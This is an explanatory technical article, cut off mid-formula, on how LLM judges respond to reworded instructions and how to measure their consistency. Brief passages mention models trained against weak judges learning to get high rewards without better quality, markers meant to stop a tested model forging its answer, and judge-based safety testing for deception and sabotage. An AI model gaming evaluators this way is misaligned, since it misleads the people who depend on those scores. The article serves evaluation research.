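# Robustness of LLM evaluators to reworded instructions, and the effect of training on varied prompts

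## What an LLM evaluator is and what its prompt contains

An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a large language model that scores or compares texts according to a written instruction. The texts, such as chatbot replies, summaries or agent transcripts, usually come from other language models. The evaluator receives the instruction and the texts in its prompt and returns a verdict, which may be a number, a label or a preference for one answer over another.

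The instruction is written in ordinary language, so it can be worded in many ways. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Pick the answer with fewer factual errors" mean nearly the same thing, yet an evaluator may favour answer A under one wording and answer B under the other. An evaluator is robust to rewording to the extent that its verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes.

People turned to LLM evaluators because expert graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a text shares with a reference answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested LLM graders on student essays, biology questions and responses to harmful requests. In several cases the best method matched or beat non-expert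 human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, though the human comparison was a small pilot.

### The parts of an evaluator prompt

A complete evaluator prompt can be quite short. This one, for a science quiz, has five parts:

| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an impartial marker of science answers. |
| Criterion | Prefer the answer that gives the correct physical cause. Ignore length and style. |
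| Item | Question: Why does ice float on water? Answer A: Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it. Answer B: Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise. |
| Answer scale | Choose A or B. Do not declare a tie. |
| Output form | Write one sentence of reasoning. Then, on a new line, write "Verdict:" and the letter. |

The item changes from one example to the next, and the fixed text around it is called the instruction template. A longer criterion that spells out what earns each score is usually called a rubric. The term "prompt format" covers the template's wording, layout and required form of answer.

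Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, write the evaluator's input as $x = (p, i, r)$, where $p$ is the evaluation protocol (the task description and rubric), $i$ is the question or request, and $r$ is the response or pair of responses. The evaluator outputs a critique $c$ and a judgement $j$, though some evaluators give only the judgement. Rewording the instructions changes only $p$. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, instead define the input as a question and two responses, with no term for the instructions. This suits their study of how evaluators perform on new questions and responses, but it does not capture the effect of wording.

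The output form matters because software has to find the verdict in the evaluator's reply. *Model Grading*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the graders in its testing software Inspect, describes a default template with slots for the question, the answer, the criterion and the grading instructions. The grader reasons first and ends with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and a search pattern extracts the letter. A user who rewrites the instructions to request another form must change the pattern too. If the software finds no grade, it leaves the sample unscored, so a change of format can lose verdicts even when the model judged the answer correctly.

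The same documentation includes a template for detecting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. The template has no reference answer. A response counts as "correct" if it disputes the misinformation, so the label's meaning depends entirely on the template.

### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

The ice prompt is pairwise, meaning the evaluator is given two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer. Deleting Answer B and replacing the choice of letters with a scale would make the ice prompt pointwise. The pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, has a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A yes/no question about one answer ("Does the summary agree with the document?") is also essentially pointwise, though Wang and colleagues count it as a separate task, classification.

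The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging depends largely on whether there is a second answer to compare, and often there isn't. For example, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes evaluators that check each step of an agent's work before the agent proceeds, so they see only one step at a time. Pairwise judging can also be slower. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a model against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training it against a pointwise one. The order of the answers can also affect pairwise judgments, since many models favour whichever answer they see first (or second). Wang and colleagues ran every comparison twice in most of their pairwise tests, swapping the answers the second time.

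Scoring and pairwise comparison can give different impressions of the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models use both modes to judge two good answers to each of 29 questions. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between paired answers was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. In pairwise mode, the same models still picked winners. Switching from scores to choices changes the task, so a verdict that changes with the mode is poor evidence about the effect of wording.

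### Prompted models, trained evaluators and reward models

The simplest evaluator is a general-purpose model, such as a GPT or Claude model, with an evaluator prompt and no further training. Its criteria come from the prompt, so a user can adapt it to a new task by editing a few sentences. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the judging ability of such models, describes the drawback of this flexibility: the output may depend on the prompt's wording, the order of the responses and chance.

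A fine-tuned evaluator is a model, often a smaller one with openly available weights, that a developer has trained further on examples of judging. It still reads a prompt and writes a verdict. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, write that developers build these evaluators because sending text to an outside company's model can leak private data, and because the opacity of that model makes results hard to reproduce. In the usual procedure they describe, the developer collects questions, responses and evaluations, designs a prompt template, and trains the model on the data in that template. The template determines which wordings the evaluator sees in training.

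A reward model returns a number and usually no explanation. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, by minimising $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $s_w$ rises relative to $s_l$. A conventional reward model learns its criteria from the training data and reads no evaluation instruction, so the problem of rewording applies instead to prompted and fine-tuned evaluators. Some systems combine features of both kinds. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a "generative" reward model that reasons in text and then gives its confidence that a response beats a fixed reference. Its developers built it by fine-tuning a language model on special-purpose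 prompts, so rewording those prompts could affect its output.

Two training methods account for most fine-tuned evaluators. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good evaluations. Each training example pairs a full prompt $x$ with a target evaluation $y^+$, and training lowers $-\log M(y^+ \mid x)$, which raises the probability that the model $M$ gives to the target. Human-labelled data often contain the right verdict without any reasoning, so developers commonly sample evaluations from a stronger "teacher" model and keep the ones whose verdict matches the label. For the ice question, they would keep those that end in A. Since $x$ includes the template, SFT makes the right verdict more probable under that template's wording, but the loss has no term for other wordings.

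Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the evaluations that SFT throws away. An example now has three parts: the prompt, an evaluation $y^+$ with the right verdict and an evaluation $y^-$ with the wrong one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M(y^+ \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M(y^- \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss falls when the model comes to favour the right evaluation over the wrong one by more than the frozen copy did, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to that copy. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 evaluations per prompt from a teacher, sorted them by verdict and trained on DPO and SFT losses together. In a long critique only a few words settle the verdict, so they added examples with the critique removed and the instruction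 changed to request the verdict alone. A newer route, reinforcement learning, needs no teacher's explanations, as Singh and colleagues note: the developer rewards the model whenever its own verdict matches the label.

### Temperature, and why an evaluator can disagree with itself

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token $k$, and the software draws one at random with probability

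$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at $T = 1$ an evaluator gives verdict A a probability of 0.6 and verdict B 0.4. Two runs on the identical prompt will then agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). At $T = 0.5$ the probability of A rises to about 0.69. At $T = 0$ the software always takes the highest-scoring token, and every run should return A.

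In practice, a model may give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the main cause to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, which can change that order, and when two tokens are almost tied, the small difference can change which one the model picks. He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After He rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 replies were identical.

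The effect on verdicts varies greatly between tasks. Yagubyan ran each pairwise comparison 50 times at temperature 1 and found that on average 13.6% of runs departed from the majority verdict. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of chance alone, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs and deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, kept the prompt and settings fixed over three runs. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the most consistent of their three models returned the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Self-agreement was high in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), where models scored conversations on one narrow criterion at a time,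 using a prompt that the educational non-profit Khan Academy had refined over many rounds. Even at temperature 1, the models' agreement with themselves, corrected for chance, was between 0.886 and 0.969, where 1 is perfect.

Lowering the temperature makes an evaluator's output more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling in a test of detecting factual errors in summaries, their best model's balanced accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for an average single run with sampling and 80.6% for a majority vote over three runs.

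Users also cannot always fix the temperature. Inspect drops the setting when an OpenAI model is reasoning, which newer models such as GPT-6 Luna do by default. Inspect's default templates also put a new random code in every grading request to stop the model under test from forging the markers around its answer. No two of these prompts are therefore exactly the same. Measuring the effect of rewording requires first knowing how often the evaluator changes its verdict when the instructions stay the same.

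### Where evaluators are used and why their prompts change

LLM evaluators are most familiar from benchmarks, where they mark open-ended answers that no simple answer key could cover. Safety testing also relies on them. Anthropic has assessed every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an open-source toolbox. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

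In training, an evaluator's verdicts become the rewards for another model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training and data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the developers document them only in part. Faults in the evaluator affect the model being trained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, models trained against judges that did not reason before answering learned to get high rewards without a matching gain in quality. Small choices in the prompt can also matter. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash had a judge mark research reports as satisfying, partly satisfying or failing each criterion. The middle mark often disagreed with experts' judgments, so the developers converted the three marks into two.

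People seldom use a trained evaluator with its original prompt for long. Users add their own criteria, and engineers change the output format so that their software can read it. Researchers who compare several evaluators sometimes adapt each one's template to test sets it was not built for, as Huang and colleagues did. Others give every evaluator the same prompt to make the comparison fair. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the code for RewardBench, a widely used test of evaluators, includes separate templates for several trained judges and a default for general models, and anyone who uses the default throughout may be giving the trained judges wording they never saw in training. The verdict should change when a new criterion calls for a different judgement, but not when only the layout or phrasing changes, which usually leaves the requested judgement the same.

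A user would want to know how much rewording the instruction changes an evaluator's verdicts, beyond the changes that chance produces. They would also want to know whether training an evaluator on many wordings instead of one makes it more robust to wordings it wasn't trained on.

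## When two instructions ask for the same judgement

A rewording changes the words of an instruction template without changing the judgement it requests. To state this exactly, let $v^*(t, x)$ be the correct verdict on item $x$ under template $t$, meaning the verdict a careful, competent reader would reach by following the instruction. Two templates $t$ and $t'$ are rewordings of each other if:

1. both offer the same labels, with the same meanings;
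2. $v^*(t, x) = v^*(t', x)$ for every item $x$ the evaluator might receive; and
3. they differ only in their words, so the layout and the required form of answer stay the same.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for evaluators' sensitivity to wording, uses a similar definition: two instructions that request the same decision on the same item and "differ only in surface wording". One of its pairs consists of "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

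The second condition is about the correct verdict, which may differ from the one the evaluator returns. If a changed verdict counted as proof that the instruction's meaning had changed, every evaluator would be robust by definition. Researchers therefore need evidence that the two instructions are equivalent, and that evidence can't depend on the evaluator's answers.

### Rewording and other changes to a prompt

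Only some changes to the ice prompt from the previous section should leave answer A as the correct verdict.

| What changes | Example | Should the correct verdict stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Prefer the answer that gives the correct physical cause" becomes "Choose the answer whose physical explanation is right" | Yes |
| Layout | The criterion moves below the two answers | Yes |
| Output form | The evaluator gives the letter alone, with no sentence of reasoning | Yes |
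| Language | The instructions are in German | Yes, if the translation is faithful |
| Answer scale | The evaluator rates its preference from 1 to 5 | Only after converting one scale to the other |
| Criterion | "Prefer the shorter answer" | No |
| Mode | The evaluator scores answer A alone from 1 to 10 | No, because the question is different |
| Item | Answers A and B swap places | No, the correct letter becomes B |

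Converting between scales requires a choice that the original instruction doesn't settle. To make their five-point coherence scale binary, Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as high and everything else as low. They note that a different cut-off would have given a different result.

A good evaluator should also withstand changes in layout and output format, so these are worth testing too. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, compares labels across changes in task structure, presentation format and whether the model is asked for a confidence rating. None of these changes is strictly a rewording.

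Other researchers count a wider range of changes as paraphrase. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each evaluator prompt. They later sorted the differences into six kinds: the role given to the judge, sentence structure, the presentation of criteria, the strictness of the output format, the amount of context, and formality. Turning a list of criteria into prose changes the layout, and a stricter output format changes the form of the output, so if an evaluator gives a different verdict under one of these variants, the wording may not be the cause.

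A few of the variants also change what the evaluator is asked to judge. The original prompt for rating general quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One supposed paraphrase lists accuracy, completeness and whether the answer fully addresses the question, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An inventive answer with a small factual error could deserve a higher score under the original than under the first paraphrase. The general-quality prompts produced some of the lowest agreement in the study, and part of that disagreement may be appropriate because the criteria differ. In two of the families for judging summaries, the fourth variant adds a reference summary that the others lack.

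Even changes in wording alone can differ greatly in their effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewordings of one annotation prompt. Using synonyms moved the model's labels by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses produced gaps of 8 to 28 points from the other phrasings. A test that uses only synonyms could therefore make a model look more stable than it is.

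### Hard cases

"Factually correct" and "accurate" are near-synonyms, but "accurate" can also mean precise, so the two may lead to different judgements on borderline items. Light travels at about 299,792 kilometres per second, so a reader might accept "Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second" as correct but hesitate to call it accurate. The two terms are interchangeable for clear items such as "Light travels at 300 kilometres per second", which is neither correct nor accurate.

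Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that equivalence is a property of the pair of instructions, not of the item, because both prompts contain exactly the same item text. Differences in the item therefore cannot explain a change in judgement, but two near-synonyms can still call for different judgements on particular items. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming the words are synonyms, and that the threshold for a "yes" may shift between phrasings.

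A pair from Subasic and colleagues has the same difficulty. They ask a model whether a response is "understandable" in one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" in the other. A dense technical reply can be understandable without being easy. The researchers treat the two questions as having the same literal content, but they explain why a model might answer them differently using Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners draw inferences from a speaker's choice of words. Adding "and easy" suggests that ease is in doubt, which may raise the standard for a "yes". If competent human readers would also raise their standard, the correct verdict on a borderline reply has changed, and the pair fails the second condition.

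"Is this statement factually correct?" and "Does this statement contain factual errors?" require the same judgement, but their correct labels are opposite. A perfect evaluator given 100 true statements would answer YES to the first question and NO to the second every time. Software that only compares the labels would record 100 disagreements.

This mistake helped spoil the first version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. In one of its factuality templates, the judge had to decide whether a response contained errors and answer NO if it was accurate. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every model, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark, since real sensitivity to wording would probably vary between models. The 75 items were also written into the code, although they were described as coming from existing benchmarks. In pairwise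 comparisons, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose A looked perfect.

Converting the labels to a common meaning before comparing them would fix the scoring, but the test would then also measure how well the model handles negated questions, which is a separate skill. The new version has no inverted templates. The researchers note that leaving them out can only raise measured consistency, because inverted pairs are among the hardest.

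Adding "Explain your reasoning first" to an instruction leaves the criterion, the item and the labels unchanged, so the correct verdict stays the same. It is still not a rewording, because it changes the output form and lets the model work through the problem before answering. People usually add the request to get better verdicts. When reasoning corrects a wrong verdict, it would be misleading to count the change as instability. Subasic and colleagues class requests for step-by-step reasoning as deliberate modifications, separate from paraphrases. Their general-quality prompts all ask for a brief explanation, which keeps this factor constant.

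Two JudgeSense templates ask for the same judgement but put the query in different places. One begins "Which passage is more relevant to the query" and then gives the query, which starts 46.4% of the way through the template. The other gives the query before the instruction, starting 9.0% of the way through. Because both layout and wording differ, either could cause a changed verdict. Reading difficulty also varies within pairs, by as much as 3.7 US school grades.

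Reworded instructions can also differ unintentionally in the output format they specify. Three of the five relevance templates require the letter alone, while the other two use only "Reply with A or B" or "Answer A or B". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the software could not read 32.7% of its replies in one arm of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement came from unreadable replies and do not treat this result as evidence about wording.

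### How researchers check equivalence

The cheapest checks compare the texts of the two prompts. Subasic and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity between their paired prompts was 0.93, where 1 is the maximum and 0.80 is a common threshold for high similarity. They also measured word overlap with the Jaccard index,

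$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which divides the number of distinct words the prompts share by the number of distinct words in either. The average was 0.38. The two figures together suggest that the prompts have similar content in different words.

Neither word overlap nor embedding similarity can establish that two instructions ask for the same judgement. "Is this statement correct?" and "Is this statement incorrect?" share three of their five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6, yet their correct answers are opposite. The average embedding similarity of 0.93 also includes the general-quality prompts, which have different criteria.

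Embedding similarity also did not predict how consistently the evaluators answered; the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant. Nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, which weakens this evidence because a correlation is harder to detect over such a narrow range.

Language models can also rate the pairs. Three models gave the prompts in Subasic and colleagues' study average similarity ratings of 79%, 81% and 84%. Two of them, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, were also among the judges under test, so the check was not fully independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried a model-based check, which approved every pair. They discarded the result as circular because the checking models had consulted the code that generated the templates and the tests for equivalence, instead of judging the prompts as written.

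Human ratings are more direct. Subasic and colleagues showed each pair of prompts to three people, who rated how far the two required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, so people saw the prompts as close in meaning but not always identical. The raters largely agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.78. But the average can hide a few bad pairs, and the general-quality prompts show that some pairs needed closer scrutiny.

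#### The JudgeSense template audit

After the failure of their first version, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote an automatic audit that examines the finished prompts. It enforces four properties:

- **Label space:** both templates request the same set of answers, such as YES and NO.
- **Polarity:** no label has opposite meanings in the two templates, and neither template asks the inverted question.
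- **Construct:** each template uses vocabulary from its own task, so a coherence template has to ask about coherence.
- **Non-triviality:** the two templates are not near-duplicates.

All 20 templates passed the audit. It would have caught the inverted template, but it can't show that two instructions ask for the same judgement. In the construct check, for example, the researchers themselves decided which terms to group together, such as "factually correct" and "accurate".

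Each of the benchmark's four tasks has five templates, which make ten pairs per task and 40 in all. All 880 items draw on these 40 pairs, so a few raters could check the whole set. The researchers acknowledge that no independent person or model scored the pairs for equivalence before the release. They published every template so that readers can judge equivalence themselves. They describe a shift in meaning as a less likely but still possible explanation for their results.

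Judging by their wording, most of the pairs seem equivalent. "Rate the coherence of this text" and "Score this text's coherence" are hard to tell apart, and both templates define the ends of the scale in the same way. The preference templates match a little less closely, since the response to be chosen is the "better" one in some, the "stronger" one in others and the one "of higher quality" in the rest.

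#### An earlier test of automatic paraphrases

Before either of these studies, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is feasible to check large numbers of paraphrases by hand. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased instructions for general language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and one member of the team checked every result. The checker accepted 90.0% of 2,429 paraphrases for LMENTRY, a set of simple word tasks, and 84.5% of 2,615 for the harder BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of the paraphrases, and both people accepted about 86%.

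The checkers looked for coherence and relevance to the task, which is a looser standard than requiring the same correct answer on every item. The model was also much weaker than current ones, so we can infer little from the acceptance rates about paraphrases written today.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that their method worked well enough to make manual checking unnecessary. Skipping the check may be reasonable when results are averaged over some 200 paraphrases per task, because a few bad ones have little effect. It is riskier when a study compares verdicts under only two wordings, because one faulty paraphrase can create disagreement on every item that uses it.

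### Do people also change their answers?

People also respond to wording, so it may be unfair to expect perfect stability from a model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which answers depended on whether a question asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Such effects are larger for opinions than for facts. Vague criteria probably add to the problem. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) gave annotators several wordings of a request to mark the important parts of a text. It notes that people differ over what "important" means and so depend heavily on the instructions.

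Subasic and colleagues had 10 experienced annotators, recruited through a freelance agency, rate 650 data points using the study's reworded prompts. At least three people rated each example. No one rated the same example under two wordings in a row, which made it harder to repeat an earlier answer from memory. The annotators' agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two sets of ratings. The researchers used this as the human standard and estimated that rewording reduced agreement by 0.07. The models averaged only 0.40 across reworded prompts.

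The comparison has several weaknesses:

- **The task may have been easier for people.** The paper's appendix labels one family of prompts as belonging to the user study. Those prompts all ask how much of a reference answer's information a response conveys, so they avoid the shifting criteria of the general-quality family. If these were the wordings people used, the fairest comparison is with the models' average on the same kind of task, which was 0.39.
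- **The scale is unclear.** The researchers say they normalised the human figures to run from 0 to 1. Kappa can be negative, so if they rescaled it from a range of −1 to 1, a reported 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60.
- **The human figure probably includes differences between people.** Each model's score compares the model with itself, whereas several people rated each example. Individual annotators may therefore be steadier than 0.80 suggests.

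The first two problems could make people look steadier than they are, and the third could make them look less steady than they are. Even at 0.60, the annotators would be well above the models' 0.39 on the similar task. The study therefore supports the idea that people cope better with rewording, but how much better is uncertain.

Subasic and colleagues also cite earlier research as evidence that people's judgements change only a little when instructions are reworded. They write that paraphrasing a set of guidelines reduced annotators' kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, and cite Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek (2014), *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German*. That paper contains neither figure and no test of paraphrased guidelines. It describes how researchers improved their instructions for marking names in German text by clarifying rules and adding examples. Four annotators who helped to refine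 the guidelines had an average kappa of 0.63. Three new annotators, working only from the improved text, reached 0.74 and worked 50% faster.

The fall from 0.81 to 0.72 that Benikova and colleagues found should not serve as a human benchmark for rewording, because the new guidelines contained more information and different people used them. A better benchmark would come from having the same people judge the same items under each of two wordings, with enough time between sessions to forget their answers.

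## How to measure robustness to rewording

Rewording an instruction can change an evaluator's individual verdicts, its overall accuracy or its ranking of the systems under test. These don't always change together, so an evaluator can look robust on one measure and fragile on another. Some measures require knowing the correct verdicts, while others only compare the evaluator's results across wordings.

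### Accuracy under each wording

When the correct verdicts are known, the simplest approach is to compute accuracy separately for each wording. Let $v(t,x)$ be the verdict the evaluator returns on item $x$ under template $t$, and let $v^*(x)$ be the correct verdict, which is the same for every rewording. Over $n$ items,

$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[v(t,x) = v^*(x)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers who test $K$ wordings usually report the mean, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \text{Acc}(t)$, the worst case, $\min_t \text{Acc}(t)$, and the spread, $\max_t \text{Acc}(t) - \min_t \text{Acc}(t)$.

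The mean estimates how well the evaluator will do under a typical wording, but it can hide a very bad one. The worst case and the spread help reveal bad wordings, but both tend to look worse as the number of wordings $K$ grows, so a worst case over five wordings isn't comparable with one over fifty. A narrower spread isn't always an improvement. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary language tasks, not judging. Putting every wording of an example in the same training batch narrowed the spread compared with using one wording per batch, but mainly because accuracy under the best wording fell.

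All three figures depend on averages, in which changed verdicts can cancel out. Suppose an evaluator checks ten statements, of which 1 to 5 are true and 6 to 10 are false. Under one wording it misjudges statements 1 and 6, and under another it misjudges 2 and 7. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread is zero, but four of the ten verdicts changed.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same kinds of task, captures these hidden changes with a "local" span. Let $s(t,x)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The local span is the average gap between the best and worst wording for each item:

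$$\text{span}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left(\max_t s(t,x) - \min_t s(t,x)\right)$$

The ordinary spread, or "global" span, is never larger than the local span. The fraction $1 - \text{span}_{\text{global}}/\text{span}_{\text{local}}$ is the share of item-level variation that comes from particular wordings suiting particular items. In the example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the fraction is 1. In Sadrieh's experiments this interaction accounted for 54% of the variation on average, so choosing the best overall wording would have left much of the variation.

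An item that the model gets wrong under every wording has a local span of zero, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Sadrieh therefore also reports variation with such items excluded.

### Agreement between wordings

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict under two wordings:

$$A(t,t') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[v(t,x) = v(t',x)]$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate, computed over all the prompt pairs in a task, the Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS). Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, so it can be used on unlabelled items. But some of the agreement it counts arises by chance, especially when the evaluator gives one label most of the time.

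Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but kept the same proportion of each label. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 items under two wordings, with these results:

| | Wording 2: yes | Wording 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording 1: yes** | 90 | 5 |
| **Wording 1: no** | 5 | 0 |

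The wordings agree on 90 items, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each says yes 95 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

which is slightly worse than chance. The evaluator did keep its verdict on 90% of items, but the two wordings never agreed on which items deserved a no. If no means "this response is dangerous", that is a serious failure.

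Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. With the same 90 agreements but 50 yes verdicts under each wording, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. It is therefore best to report raw agreement, kappa and the proportion of each label. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, raw agreement was higher on binary tasks than on the others (0.32 against 0.14), but chance-corrected agreement was lower (0.21 against 0.28).

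The same correction applies when researchers compare an evaluator with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that raw agreement with human verdicts exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, because 84.9% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the remaining difference may arise because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

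On a five-point rating scale, ordinary kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores, so a one-point change counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point change. Reporting exact agreement alongside it is useful, because a one-point change can still matter if a user accepts only answers that score 5.

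With more than two wordings, researchers can count how often all $K$ verdicts match or average the agreement over pairs. Suppose four of five wordings produce yes and one produces no. The verdicts aren't unanimous, but six of the ten possible pairs agree. For an item where label $c$ appears $n_c$ times, the pairwise agreement is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{K(K-1)}$$

Fleiss' kappa takes the share of pairs of wordings that give the same verdict on an item, averages it over items, and then corrects for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles ordered scales. The share of items on which all wordings agree usually falls as wordings are added, so it is not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

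### Correlation with human scores and rankings of systems

Many studies validate an evaluator by correlating its scores with human ones. If $a_x$ is the evaluator's score for item $x$, $h_x$ is the human score, and bars denote averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_x (a_x - \bar a)(h_x - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (a_x - \bar a)^2 \sum_x (h_x - \bar h)^2}}$$

In the ten-statement example, both wordings have a correlation of 0.6 with the correct labels, although they disagree on four statements. Correlation also does not detect a uniform shift. If a new wording lowers every score by one point, $r$ stays the same, but a system that needed a 4 to pass may now fail.

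Subasic and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On three datasets with public human scores, the original prompt's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best-performing wording's, even though many individual verdicts changed. An evaluator's correlation with human scores is therefore poor evidence that its verdicts are stable.

When the purpose is to compare systems, what matters is whether rewording changes their order. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of $N$ systems:

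$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so reversing one pair gives $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

Stable verdicts and stable rankings don't always go together. The general-quality prompts in Subasic and colleagues' study had an average Fleiss' kappa of only 0.28, yet on one set of dialogues all five wordings produced the same ranking of four systems. Prompts for judging whether an answer was correct had a higher average kappa, 0.47, but on one question-answering dataset tau averaged only 0.18. The systems there may have been so close in quality that a few changed verdicts reordered them. Tau ignores the margins between systems, so the score gaps are worth reporting too.

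### The repeat baseline

An evaluator can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. To separate this from the effect of wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues give each item to the judge four times, twice under template A and twice under template B. They then subtract its agreement on repeats from its agreement across wordings:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

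A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

Probability theory shows what this difference measures. For one item, let $p_k$ be the probability that the evaluator gives label $k$ under template A, and let $q_k$ be the probability under template B. If the calls are independent:

1. A verdict under A matches a verdict under B with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$.
2. Two verdicts under A match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, and two under B match with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$. The average repeat agreement is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$.
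3. Subtracting gives

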